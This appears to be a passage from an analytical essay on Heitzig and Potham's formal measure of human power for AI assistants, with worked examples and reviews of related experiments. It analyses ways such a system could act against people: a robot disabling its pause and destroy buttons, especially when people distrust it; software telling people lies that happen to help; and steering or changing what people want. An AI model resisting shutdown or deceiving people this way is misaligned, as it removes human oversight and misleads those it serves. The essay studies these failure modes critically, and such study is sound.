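The software Heitzig and Potham describe usually takes the action that scores best. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects from the action, in bits, and β_r sets how strictly it maximises. At β_r = 5, it takes an action that is one bit better 32 times as often as the alternative. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which strict maximisation could seriously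 damage. The calculations below assume strict maximisation unless they mention β_r.

### How many options to offer

Suppose the software can offer Ana a menu of k rooms, and each choice leads reliably to its own room. The rooms are the possible goals, and the example ignores discounting and her starting state. The option she wants has a value of 1 and the other k − 1 options have a value of 0, so a Boltzmann-rational Ana picks the right one with probability

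C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Her effective number of goals is k × C^ζ. One more option raises k by a proportion of about 1/k and lowers C^ζ by a proportion of about ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Her power is greatest when the two are equal, which gives Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu:

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options.

| Options | Chance that Ana gets the room she wants | Power | Empowerment |
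|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 73 | 22% | 1.80 bits | 6.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.6 bits |

A system that maximised empowerment would offer Ana as many options as it could, because empowerment doesn't account for her mistakes. The measure of power limits the menu, but it gives five options and 73 options the same score, even though most people would much rather have five.

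Even with the best menu, Ana ends up in the wrong room almost half the time. Substituting the best k into the formula for C gives a success rate of about 1 − 1/ζ, regardless of β unless β is very small. If Ana became more reliable and her β rose to 4, the software would lengthen the menu to 54 options, and she would still succeed only about half the time.

That might be acceptable for library books, which she can put back, but it would be terrible for medicines. The formula scores both cases the same way because it counts only whether she attains her goal, not how bad the other results are. A designer could raise ζ to about 7, which would shorten the menu to three options and let Ana succeed 91% of the time. But the same ζ would then apply to everything else the software did.

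Without this preference for reliability, Ana's mistakes would not limit the menu. At ζ = 1, each added option raises her effective number of goals, which approaches a limit of about 20. If she is equally likely to want any of 100 rooms, she gets the one she wants 10% of the time when the software offers 19 of them and 17% of the time when it offers all 100. An assistant designed only to help with tonight's goal would therefore offer all 100 rooms.

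The formula also assumes a flat list. With 16 rooms in one list, Ana succeeds 57% of the time and has 2.39 bits of power. If the software sorts the rooms into four clearly labelled groups of four, and she makes two Boltzmann choices instead of one, she succeeds 71% of the time and has 3.02 bits. Better organisation can therefore help her more than removing options.

Psychologists have looked for a similar effect, called choice overload, in real people. In the best-known experiment, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), a grocery shop offered tastings of either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More customers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction with their choice at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from six.

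*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged seven options and the large ones 34. On average, the larger menus had virtually no effect, though results varied considerably between studies. Attempts to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket and the chocolate experiment in a laboratory had found no overload.

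Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, instead found a significant overall effect after accounting for the conditions that strengthen or weaken it. The disagreement has lasted, and Zhang and Xu later said the findings were widely seen as inconsistent, even among meta-analyses. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's summary of a 2024 study of online recommendations, Long and colleagues advise retailers to find the best number through careful planning and testing.

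None of this tests the menu formula directly. The modelled Ana knows what she wants and sometimes picks something else, whereas researchers usually chose unfamiliar products so that participants would have no strong preferences. Most of the jam customers who saw the large display bought nothing, but the modelled Ana has to choose something. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that people with clear prior preferences were more satisfied with larger menus and more likely to choose something. These people are the most like the modelled Ana, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that long menus keep people who have a goal from choosing what they want. At ζ = 2, the formula favours six jams over 24 only if β is below about 2.6.

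### Asking for confirmation

Suppose Ana can tell the software to print a drawing or to delete it, and neither can be undone. She gives the order and then confirms it a fixed number of times, so that she answers k times in all. Each answer is wrong with probability ε. The software obeys if all k answers agree, and otherwise starts again from the beginning. In each round:

- it does what she wants with probability (1 − ε)^k
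- it does the opposite with probability ε^k, because she gave the wrong order and then confirmed it every time
- it starts again with the remaining probability, q

Each answer takes one time step. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham therefore discount a success in the first round by γ^k, in the second by γ^2k, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q)

The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham uses the same formula without the first γ^k, so a success in the first round counts in full however many confirmations it took. The omission changes the answer when ε = 10% and γ = 0.99.

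| Confirmations after the order | C in the 2026 paper | C in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One | **0.964** | 0.984 |
| Two | 0.958 | **0.988** |
| Three | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The software asks for one confirmation in the later paper and two in the earlier one. The earlier calculation looks like a slip, because the general equations of the 2025 paper discount every step except the last, and applying them here also makes one confirmation the best choice.

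This error does little harm, because the difference between one confirmation and two is less than 0.02 bits in either version. If the software chose by softmax with β_r = 5, it would ask once only about 6% more often than it asked twice. But getting one factor wrong in one formula changes what a strict maximiser does, and nobody would notice the error by watching the software, since both choices look sensible.

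The error rate matters more. With the 2026 formula and γ = 0.99, the software asks Ana for no confirmations if she errs 1% of the time, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 48%, it asks for only one, because she so often fails to confirm a correct order.

These results also depend on the kind of error, because they assume that each answer is an independent slip. Suppose instead that on 10% of occasions Ana thinks the button marked "clear" means "print". She will confirm her mistake every time the software asks. Asking once lowers C from 0.891 to 0.882, since it takes time and corrects nothing. Telling her what is about to happen to the drawing would help, but the software has a reason to do this only if its human model includes such false beliefs.

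The software also has a reason to ask that is unrelated to mistakes. Ana loses her choice once the drawing is printed or deleted, so delay preserves her power for longer. Heitzig and Potham note that software that also gives weight to her later power will ask more often. They expect it to carry out the order eventually, because she could not attain her goal if it never did. Still, this is a poor reason to keep someone waiting, since Ana wanted the drawing printed and would probably not see the extra time to choose as a benefit.

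A system that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, and if it discounted later effects, it would obey at once.

### Making promises

The robot with two buttons, which can do task A or task B, shows why promises raise the measure. This time Ana is fully rational and wants one of the two tasks. Only the tasks count as goals, ζ is 2, and the example ignores discounting.

| What the robot does | C for A and for B | Power | Empowerment |
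|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and commits to the labels | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does A without waiting | 1, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled but responds to her choice | ½, ½ | −1 bit | 1 bit |

As in the lift, a system that maximised empowerment would set up the buttons but would have no reason to label them.

Whether the robot waits for Ana depends on how reliable it thinks she is. If she presses the wrong labelled button with probability ε, her effective number of goals is 2(1 − ε)², which falls below 1 when ε exceeds about 29%. A robot that expected her to err 30% of the time would therefore do A without asking. If she were equally likely to want either task, this would leave her worse off, because she would get the right one 50% of the time instead of 70%. A robot that underestimated her reliability would take the decision away from her unnecessarily.

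This problem disappears if waiting for the robot also counts as a goal, as in the canonical set, where every state is a separate goal. Ana would then have one more goal while she waited, and she would already have attained it. A fully rational Ana would have 1.58 bits with labelled buttons and 0.58 bits with unlabelled ones, and still 0 bits if the robot acted at once. The robot would always wait, even for someone who pressed buttons at random. Whether the robot overrides people it considers unreliable therefore depends on a technical choice about which states count as goals.

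Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under certain assumptions, a strictly maximising robot can do no better than to promise what it would have done anyway. They assume that the robot can commit at the start to a complete policy without any randomness, and that the only person present is fully rational and considers possible every action the robot hasn't ruled out. They also assume that none of the person's goals depends on whether the robot has made a promise.

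The proof compares two cases in which the robot follows its best policy, one where it promises to do so beforehand and one where it tells no one. Any plan Ana could use without the promise would work equally well with it, because the robot behaves the same way. But with the promise, she knows what the robot will do, so she can choose the best plan. None of her capabilities is lower as a result, and some are usually higher. Promising a different policy wouldn't help, since the robot has already chosen the one that gives her the most power.

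The proof assumes the robot has foreseen every situation that can arise. Suppose it has promised to keep the back door locked after ten, and its model of the world does not include fires. If it then smells smoke, a binding promise prevents it from unlocking the door, as it otherwise would. People deal with this by allowing exceptions they don't list in advance, which makes a promise more useful but less predictable.

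Nobody could take in the complete policy of the robot either, so the robot has to decide what to communicate. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has a fixed number of buttons and can label each with a different policy. Whatever her goal, Ana presses the button that serves it best. The robot therefore needs policies that together serve as many goals as possible.

They suggest adapting *k-means clustering*, a standard method of sorting items into groups, to find such a set. The robot starts with one randomly chosen goal per button and works out the best policy for each. It then assigns every goal to the button whose policy works best for it, works out a new policy for each group, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

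In Ana's building, for example, the software can open only two doors at a time. If there are four locked rooms and it opens two of them, she has 1 bit of power. If she has two labelled buttons that each open a different pair, she can reach any of the four rooms and has 2 bits. If both buttons opened the same pair, she would have only 1 bit.

### Pause and destroy buttons

An AI system that does harm because its model of people is wrong is less dangerous if people can stop it. Heitzig and Potham ask whether a robot that maximises power would let them. The robot has a pause button, which Ana can press again to restart it, and a button that permanently destroys it. The robot can enable only the pause button, both buttons or neither.

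Suppose Ana's effective number of goals is 100 while the robot is helping her and 90 while it is paused or destroyed. (The 2026 paper states these quantities in bits, but its formulas fit numbers of goals, as in the 2025 version.) Each enabled button gives her one more goal. In the simplest version of the measure, the robot tries to keep 1 divided by her effective number of goals as low as possible over time, with each step counting 0.99 times as much as the one before.

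If the robot disables both buttons, this quantity is always 1/100. If it enables only the pause button, and Ana keeps it paused for a share p of the time, the average is roughly

(1 − p)/101 + p/91

This is below 1/100 only if p is less than about 9%, which agrees with the limit of roughly 1/11 that Heitzig and Potham found numerically. The extra option is worth the occasional loss of help if the robot expects Ana to use it rarely.

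The limit for the destroy button is much lower, because its effect is permanent. If Ana would pause the robot 1% of the time, the robot enables the destroy button as well only if it expects the chance of her pressing it to be below about 0.08% per step. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the robot will leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

But how often the robot tolerates pauses depends on how useful it believes it is. In the table, Ana's total with the robot's help stays at 100 goals, while the share the robot attributes to itself varies.

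| Share of the time the robot expects Ana to pause it | It disables the pause button if it thinks it gives her more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 of her 100 goals |
| 1% | 51 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 4 |

For the second row, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives a much more reassuring limit than the table's 49. They report that the robot would disable both buttons only if Ana had about one goal left without it. Their figure seems to be an error. If she had 30 goals left while the robot was paused, the average would be 0.99/101 + 0.01/31, or about 0.0101, with the pause button enabled, and 0.0100 with both buttons disabled, so the robot would disable both. Enabling the destroy button as well would be far worse by its measure.

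The human model enters this calculation as the predicted chance that Ana presses each button. The robot leaves the pause button working when it expects people to press it rarely, which is bad for safety because people pause a machine more often when they distrust it. If Ana began to suspect that the robot was harming her and paused it more often, the robot would raise its estimate of p and might disable the button. It would do so whether her presses were deliberate or accidental, because the formula contains only how often she presses.

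Suppose the robot believes that Ana has 100 effective goals with its help and 70 without it, when in fact she has 60 with it and 70 without. About 5% of the time, she notices that something is wrong and pauses the robot. The robot calculates that it should disable the pause button, even though the button exists for this kind of situation. Doing so would also remove a way for the robot to discover its mistake, because it would see no more presses.

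An overestimate of p is therefore more dangerous than an underestimate. If the robot wrongly predicts that Ana will hardly ever pause it, it leaves the button alone and she can still use it. A cautious designer might set p too low, but this would not help much if the robot greatly overestimated its own usefulness.

Soft maximisation makes the pause button less secure even when the model is right. With 100 goals, 90 without the robot and p = 1%, enabling the button improves the long-term measure by only about 0.013 bits, because being able to stop the robot is one goal among a hundred and the axioms treat all goals alike. A robot with β_r = 5 that had to choose once between enabling only the pause button and disabling both would enable the pause button about 51% of the time.

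Ana's empowerment at a single moment depends on what she could bring about by pressing a button, not on how often she presses it. A system that maximised this empowerment would therefore have a reason to enable both buttons. But if its objective also included her future empowerment, it would have to predict whether she would destroy that empowerment, and the same difficulty would return.

The calculation that leads the robot to disable the destroy button can also protect people from themselves. In their 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals while awake but only one, staying alive, in a coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of withholding the pill, but the robot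 does so for the same reason it disables the destroy button: the person might use the option, and the result would be permanent.

It might help to have the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted, and count people's power negatively from then on, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. They propose this to protect people if the system fails, and do not apply it to the two buttons. It would give an uncorrupted robot a reason to keep some way of stopping a corrupted one. However, a corrupted robot that could still reach the buttons would probably disable them, so a dependable pause button should be somewhere the robot cannot switch it off.

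## Raising the measure by changing people or the model

Software can raise Ana's power by opening a door. Because the human model includes her mistakes, habits and beliefs, the software can also raise her power by changing those, and the formula scores a useful lie the same as a lesson. Her measured power can even rise when only the software's model of her has changed.

### Teaching, steering and ambition

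Teaching is the most welcome of these methods. At β = 3, the most Ana can get from any menu is 2.40 bits, which she gets from one with 19 options. If a lesson about the options raises her β to 4, the same menu gives her 3.43 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system would provide useful information, teach people skills and moderate conflicts fairly, though they call this an intuition.

A system that steers people into situations where they choose more accurately is harder to judge. Waiting until Ana is rested before asking her to decide seems considerate, but the software has to detect when she is rested. When Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations, they cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity, and few people would want a building to monitor them that closely.

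Suppose Ana's β is lower when she is with friends than when she is alone. The software then has a reason to get her alone before it asks. This might protect her from pressure, or it might cut her off from people whose opinions she wanted to hear.

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* opens by asking who would not like more wealth, health and power. In the discussion that followed, a critic imagined an AI system that spends Monday making someone hungrier for power, so that they are better at acquiring resources from Tuesday on. The critic could not see how a formula for empowerment would rank this below spending Monday gathering resources and giving them to the person. The essay's author replied that a system more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. This reply gives no reason against the brainwashing except that it is inefficient, and it doesn't cover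 goals that people have to reach by their own efforts, such as learning the violin.

Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this problem. C describes how well Ana would do if she had a goal, so wanting more things does not increase it. But the software still has an incentive to remove anything that would slow her down. Training her out of her habit of drifting towards the noticeboard would raise the measure by 0.41 bits, even if she enjoys reading the notices. Scruples about staff areas could lower it by nearly a bit, so the software would also have an incentive to talk her out of those.

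### False beliefs that help

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead to worse results. The example below uses the probabilities from their 2025 supplement but changes the setting to a workshop with one laser cutter. Ana and Ben each have a job to finish on the cutter, and each can offer to share it or insist on going first. The table gives their chances of finishing.

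| | Ben shares | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shares | Ana 3/4, Ben 3/4 | Ana 1/3, Ben 1 |
| Ana insists | Ana 1, Ben 1/3 | Ana 1/6, Ben 1/6 |

Ana and Ben are both fully rational. Ana does better by sharing if she expects Ben to insist, and by insisting if she expects him to share. If their beliefs about each other are correct, there are three stable outcomes: Ana insists and Ben shares, Ben insists and Ana shares, or each shares 40% of the time and finishes half the time.

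Now suppose the software tells each person that the other will insist. Both then share, and each finishes with probability 3/4. The two lies raise everyone's C from 1/2 to 3/4 compared with the third outcome. Compared with either of the other two, they help the person who would have given way but lower the other's C from 1 to 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the measure for the group is at least 1.17 bits higher with the lies than in any of the three outcomes. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the larger total might justify the manipulation.

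The benefit may not last, though. After one evening, Ana and Ben have each seen the other share. If they expect this again the next time, both will insist and each will finish with probability 1/6. Their average probability of finishing over the two evenings would then be 0.46, worse than the 0.5 they could have had without being misled. The software will take this into account only if its human model describes how people learn from such evenings.

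Honest advice can achieve most of this benefit. Suppose the software announces that it will draw lots and advise each of them privately. With probability 1/4 it will advise both to share, and otherwise it will advise one of them, chosen at random, to insist and the other to share. If it advises Ana to share, she knows there is a 60% chance that it has advised Ben to insist, so she gains nothing by ignoring the advice. If it advises her to insist, she knows that Ben will share. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Before the draw, each has a 69% chance of finishing, compared with 75% under the lies, so a strict maximiser would still lie.

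Heitzig and Potham propose discouraging this with a penalty on the divergence between people's beliefs and the system's model of how people behave. The penalty would also encourage the system to share that model with them. Heitzig and Potham do not give a formula or say how large the penalty should be, and its size is hard to set.

Suppose the penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is at most 1 bit. Ana and Ben are each completely wrong about the other, so the total gap is 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham would add the penalty to the system's reward at each moment. In the simplest version, that reward is minus the sum of 1 divided by each person's effective number of goals. Without the penalty, the lies score −3.6 and the third honest outcome scores −8, so the penalty must exceed about 2.2 per bit for that honest outcome to score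 higher than the lies.

But if Ana and Ben could each attain 100 goals, their total reward would be −0.02, and doubling the number for both would add only 0.01. With the same penalty, correcting a misunderstanding of 0.005 bits would raise the reward by more than that. A designer could avoid this by subtracting the penalty from power measured in bits instead.

The penalty would still compare beliefs with the system's model rather than with the facts, which is a more basic weakness. In the workshop example, somebody answers 90% of knocks on the inner door. If Ana knew this but the software wrongly put the figure at 20%, the software could remove the penalty by convincing her that she was mistaken, and her C would fall from 0.81 to 0.62. The software could also make a false belief come true. For instance, if Ana wrongly feared that Ben would insist, it could encourage him to do so. Since the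 penalty covers only beliefs about how people behave, it would not discourage lies about the floor plan.

### Withholding options for a person's own good

In forum debates about empowerment, critics have argued that some restrictions on dangerous drugs make the world better even though they remove options. A defender replied that addiction removes far more options than the restriction does, and that people can gain options in the long run by committing in advance not to use a drug. As with the fence at the top of the stairs, this defence requires a model of human error, so how much the system restricts people depends on that model.

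Suppose Ana can attain 100 goals, a drug would let her attain one more, and addiction would permanently reduce the number to 50. Under the assumptions of Heitzig and Potham's coma pill example, the software would make the drug available only if it estimated her chance of becoming addicted at less than about 1 in 10,000 per step.

In their approximation for the pill, the risk limit also falls with the square of the number of goals a person can attain. Somebody with 10 goals would get the pill at about 100 times the risk allowed for somebody with 100. A healthy, prosperous adult would therefore get much stricter protection than a person with few prospects, which is hard to defend.

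Restriction becomes paternalism when the model underestimates a person, which can happen just because it treats everybody as average. Suppose one person in a hundred has a 2% chance per step of becoming addicted and the others have none. The average is 0.02%, twice the limit, so software that assigned everyone the average risk would withhold the drug from everyone. If it modelled the difference in risk but could not identify the vulnerable person, it would offer the drug to everyone, because 99 people would each gain a goal and only one could come to harm. To protect that person without restricting the rest, it would need a lot of information about each person.

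Wrongly withholding something lowers the measure very little. If the software kept Ana from riding a motorcycle, she would lose one goal out of 101, or about 0.014 bits, however much she loved riding. She would also have no chance to show that she could ride safely.

People often remove tempting options from their own future choices, or make those options harder or more expensive to choose. Studer et al. (2019) describe this as *precommitment* and cite evidence that such schemes have increased retirement saving, healthy food shopping and the chances of quitting smoking. Software could similarly offer Ana a lock for the medicine cabinet and let her decide whether to use it. This respects her judgement more than locking the cabinet for her, but it won't help a naive person, who doesn't foresee the temptation.

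Some people also give up options for reasons unrelated to temptation. Critics of empowerment mention protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Being tied there is one goal among many in Heitzig and Potham's measure, and reaching it prevents the protesters from reaching most of the others for a while. Software that followed the measure would therefore have a reason to delay them, even though they understand and want the consequences.

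### Changing what people want

A system that infers people's goals can have an incentive to change them. Suppose Ana wants to go to the workshop and would get there 70% of the time, but would reach the reading room 95% of the time if she wanted that instead. If a designer scores her assistant by whether she attains her current goal, the assistant can raise its success rate from 70% to 95% by persuading her to prefer the reading room. Scoring it by her original goal removes this incentive, but then the assistant would keep sending her to the workshop even after she had changed her mind for her own reasons.

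A count over fixed possible goals avoids the problem, because Ana's power at ζ = 2 is 0.48 bits whichever room she prefers. The problem returns if the system gives likelier goals more weight, which is a middle ground between the two routes. If the software assigns equal probability to her wanting each room, the weighted average of C² is 0.70. If it persuades her to want the reading room on 90% of evenings and updates its probabilities to match, the average rises to 0.86. The measure rises by about 0.3 bits, although neither room has become easier to reach.

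People's wishes can also change without any persuasion. Some people come to want only what they can get, and philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. The woman who was never allowed to cycle may have them. An assistant that inferred her goals would find nothing to help her with. A count that included cycling among her possible goals would show that she couldn't do it, giving an assistant that used the count a reason to change her circumstances.

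Her resignation can still affect the count. If designers base the list of possible goals on what people say they want, the list may leave out cycling in a place where no woman asks for it. The human model also has to predict how she would act if she did want to cycle, and its evidence may come from women who had been discouraged from trying. Suppose it predicts that she would give up nine times in ten even with a bicycle and a safe road. Her C for cycling would then be at most 0.1, and providing both would add at most 0.01 to her effective number of goals at ζ = 2. The software would do almost nothing for her, just as if its decision had been based on her saying she didn't want to cycle.

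### Wishful thinking

Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the system's world model, setting its level of detail, or choosing the possible goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. They call this "wishful thinking" and consider the model of humans particularly vulnerable to it.

Suppose Ana's β stays at 2 while the software's estimate rises to 4. As in the earlier menu example, the software will then offer her 54 options instead of six. It will record a gain of 2.7 bits, although she will have lost 1.4 bits.

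This could happen if training adjusted the human model and the system's policy together to maximise the measure. Data on Ana's choices would not always correct the error, because several accounts of her can fit the same data. The most flattering account is that she never makes mistakes, and if the software used it, there would be no reason for it to put up signs.

Designers can cause the same drift without noticing. Suppose they train ten equally good versions of a system, and each version's estimate of people's power has a random error of typically half a bit. If they keep the version with the highest estimate, that estimate will overstate people's power by about 0.8 bits on average.

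The model's list of people can drift too. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group, every additional person with limited power lowers the total. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit, which rises to 2 bits if the model stops counting one of them. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human in very large settings, and this example suggests that designers should keep that decision out of training.

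One safeguard is to train the human model only to predict behaviour, and to hold it fixed while the system learns its policy. The 2025 paper's method holds the model fixed, but a designer could still start with a β that is too high. Trials in which an experimenter assigns the goals would help catch this mistake.

A system in use also has to update its model from observations that its own predictions have influenced. If it predicts that nobody could use the workshop and therefore leaves it locked, it will never see anyone use it. Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy. These are questions about a hypothetical case, such as one in which nobody acts on the model's answer.

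### Preparing for the system to fail

A system can give people a lot of power that they would lose if it stopped working. It may also build up abilities that only it can use. The 2025 supplement describes a robot that opens boxes of switches, each controlling one aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over those switches at once and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and people could read four of the labels, then after five boxes people would control 20 aspects of the world and the robot 30. The robot would not use its switches in this example, but its power would grow faster than people's.

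To make people less dependent on the system, Heitzig and Potham would have it assume some chance at every step that it will stop working, temporarily or permanently. They require this chance to be greater than 1 minus the system's discount factor, so more than 1% per step if the factor is 0.99.

Suppose the software can either open doors for Ana or spend 20 steps teaching her to manage them herself. If it opens the doors, she has 100 effective goals while it works and 30 once it fails. If it teaches her, she has 60 during the lessons and 90 afterwards, with or without the software, but only 30 if it fails before the lessons end. For each plan, the table gives the constant number of goals that would get the same score in the simplest version of the measure, assuming a discount factor of 0.99 and permanent failure.

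| Plan | The software assumes it never fails | It assumes a 2% chance of failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| Open the doors for her | 100 | 39 |
| Teach her | 82 | 54 |

The software teaches her if it allows for its own failure, but does the work itself if it assumes it will always be there. In this example, a failure chance of about 0.13% per step would be enough to make teaching the better plan, so Heitzig and Potham's minimum is cautious. However, a reliable system that expected to fail soon would spend time on lessons that people might never need, when they might have preferred to do something else.

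The human model also has to describe how people gain and lose skills. Suppose Ana once knew how to open the doors but has forgotten because the software has opened them for her for years. If the model assumes that her β stays the same without practice, the software will calculate that she could still open them without it, and will have no reason to teach her.

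## Experiments with assistants that widen people's options

Researchers have built a few assistants that try to widen people's options without inferring their goals, and two studies found that such assistants helped real people. Most of these assistants increase some version of empowerment instead of Heitzig and Potham's measure, so they leave out most of the human model.

### The locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of their measure in one small simulation. A robot and a simulated person shared a grid of cells, and a locked door that she could not open blocked her way to the cell she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned a model of how she would walk to each cell, then learned by trial and error how to raise her power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and β_r = 5. In all five training runs it fetched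 the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, without receiving a separate reward for any of these steps.

The result shows that the measure can lead to a sensible plan with several steps, but it hardly tests the human model. About one in ten of the simulated person's moves were still random at the end of training, but in an open grid a slip only delays her. If a slip leaves her where she is, slipping at this rate lowers her capability for a cell ten steps away from 0.90 to 0.89, given the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. Even if she slipped half the time, it would be 0.82. The robot should open the door in all these cases. No other person was present, so norms and expectations about other people played no part. Heitzig and Potham also did not compare the measure with a simpler method, and software that just counted the cells within her reach would presumably have opened the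 door too.

A proper test needs a task where the measures give different results. For example, labels on Ana's lift buttons raise her power but not her empowerment, and a very long menu does the opposite. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measure at a larger scale and testing it, but it does not seem to be out yet. There appears to be no published test of the bounded-rationality and norm parts with real people.

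### Moving obstacles

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) had already compared the two routes directly. A simulated person stands in a corner or in the centre of a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for her to move. She heads straight for her goal whenever she can. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see her goal.

One version of the assistant inferred the goal from her moves, choosing either between two candidates or among all the spaces in the grid. Another estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of her and the blocks. This version assumed that she could step into any free neighbouring space and did not allow for errors.

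The table gives the share of trials in which she reached her goal within 1,000 steps and, in brackets, the average number of steps when she did.

| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all the spaces in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
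| Increases her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked best when the list of possible goals was short and included the right one. It failed when the assistant moved a block onto the space the human wanted to reach. She stopped and waited next to the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal and left the block there. This looks like a fault in the assistant's human model as much as in goal inference itself. If the model had predicted that people wait beside a blocked goal, the assistant would have inferred from her waiting where she wanted to go. Du and colleagues note that increasing her empowerment would also have cleared the space, which is a practical reason to combine goal inference with empowerment.

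Empowerment takes a long time to compute, so Du and colleagues used a shortcut in their work with real people. The assistant simulates a few random sequences of actions and measures the variance of their end points, or how widely they are spread. In the grid, this shortcut was nearly as successful as true empowerment but took more steps, averaging 8.79 from the corner and 6.71 from the centre.

However, a wider spread of possible end points does not always mean more choice. Two end points at opposite ends of a ten-metre corridor have a variance of 25, while eleven spaced a metre apart along it have a variance of only 10. Gusts of wind that blew a person about would also increase the variance without giving them any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut assumes random disturbances are equally strong everywhere.

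### Sharing the controls

The real people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, with a program as copilot. The copilot could replace a player's action when it rated that action clearly worse than the best one. During training it received a reward for landing in the right place, but it was not given that location and had to rely on the player's recent actions. In one version it also received a small bonus for states from which random actions led to widely spread positions, so the study tested a mixture of the two routes.

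Du and colleagues first tested both versions with simulated pilots, each with a particular fault. The table shows how often the pilots landed successfully.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
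| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The faulty pilots are simple models of human error, but the copilot calculated the bonus from random actions, whichever pilot was flying. The bonus probably helped the error-prone pilot so much because mistakes do less harm when the spacecraft is steady.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots and did not tell the players how they differed. The players landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 on a seven-point scale, against 5.55). They felt more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for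 the number of questions.

This is good evidence that rewarding an assistant for keeping people's options open can make it more useful, but the bonus had to stay small. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game, and the spacecraft can then go nowhere else, so a copilot rewarded only for keeping options open would have an incentive to prevent it.

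### Measuring what people's actions change

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the variance shortcut with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the states that follow, perhaps many steps later. Ordinary empowerment instead assumes the best possible use of the available actions. A neural network estimates effective empowerment by learning which later states tend to follow which actions.

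This makes the measure depend on what people actually do, but it does not separate mistakes from choices. Suppose Ana cannot read the labels in the two-button lift and presses a button at random. Each button reliably leads to its own room, so her effective empowerment is a full bit, even though she reaches the room she wants only half the time. If she can read the labels and goes to the workshop on 90% of evenings because she likes it there, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If she goes every evening, it is 0. An assistant built to increase effective empowerment would have no reason to keep the reading room open for someone who never went there, whereas a count of possible goals would include that room.

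Myers and colleagues do prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable in the long run, and that her rewards are drawn evenly from all the ways of valuing the states. If the future counts for enough, then

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

This guarantee is useful, but it rests on a strong assumption about rewards. Most people care a lot about a few things and hardly at all about most others. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

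They first tested their method in Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as the variance shortcut but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the shortcut, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, with a program trained by imitation playing the human's part. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

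| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring rewards | Variance shortcut | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

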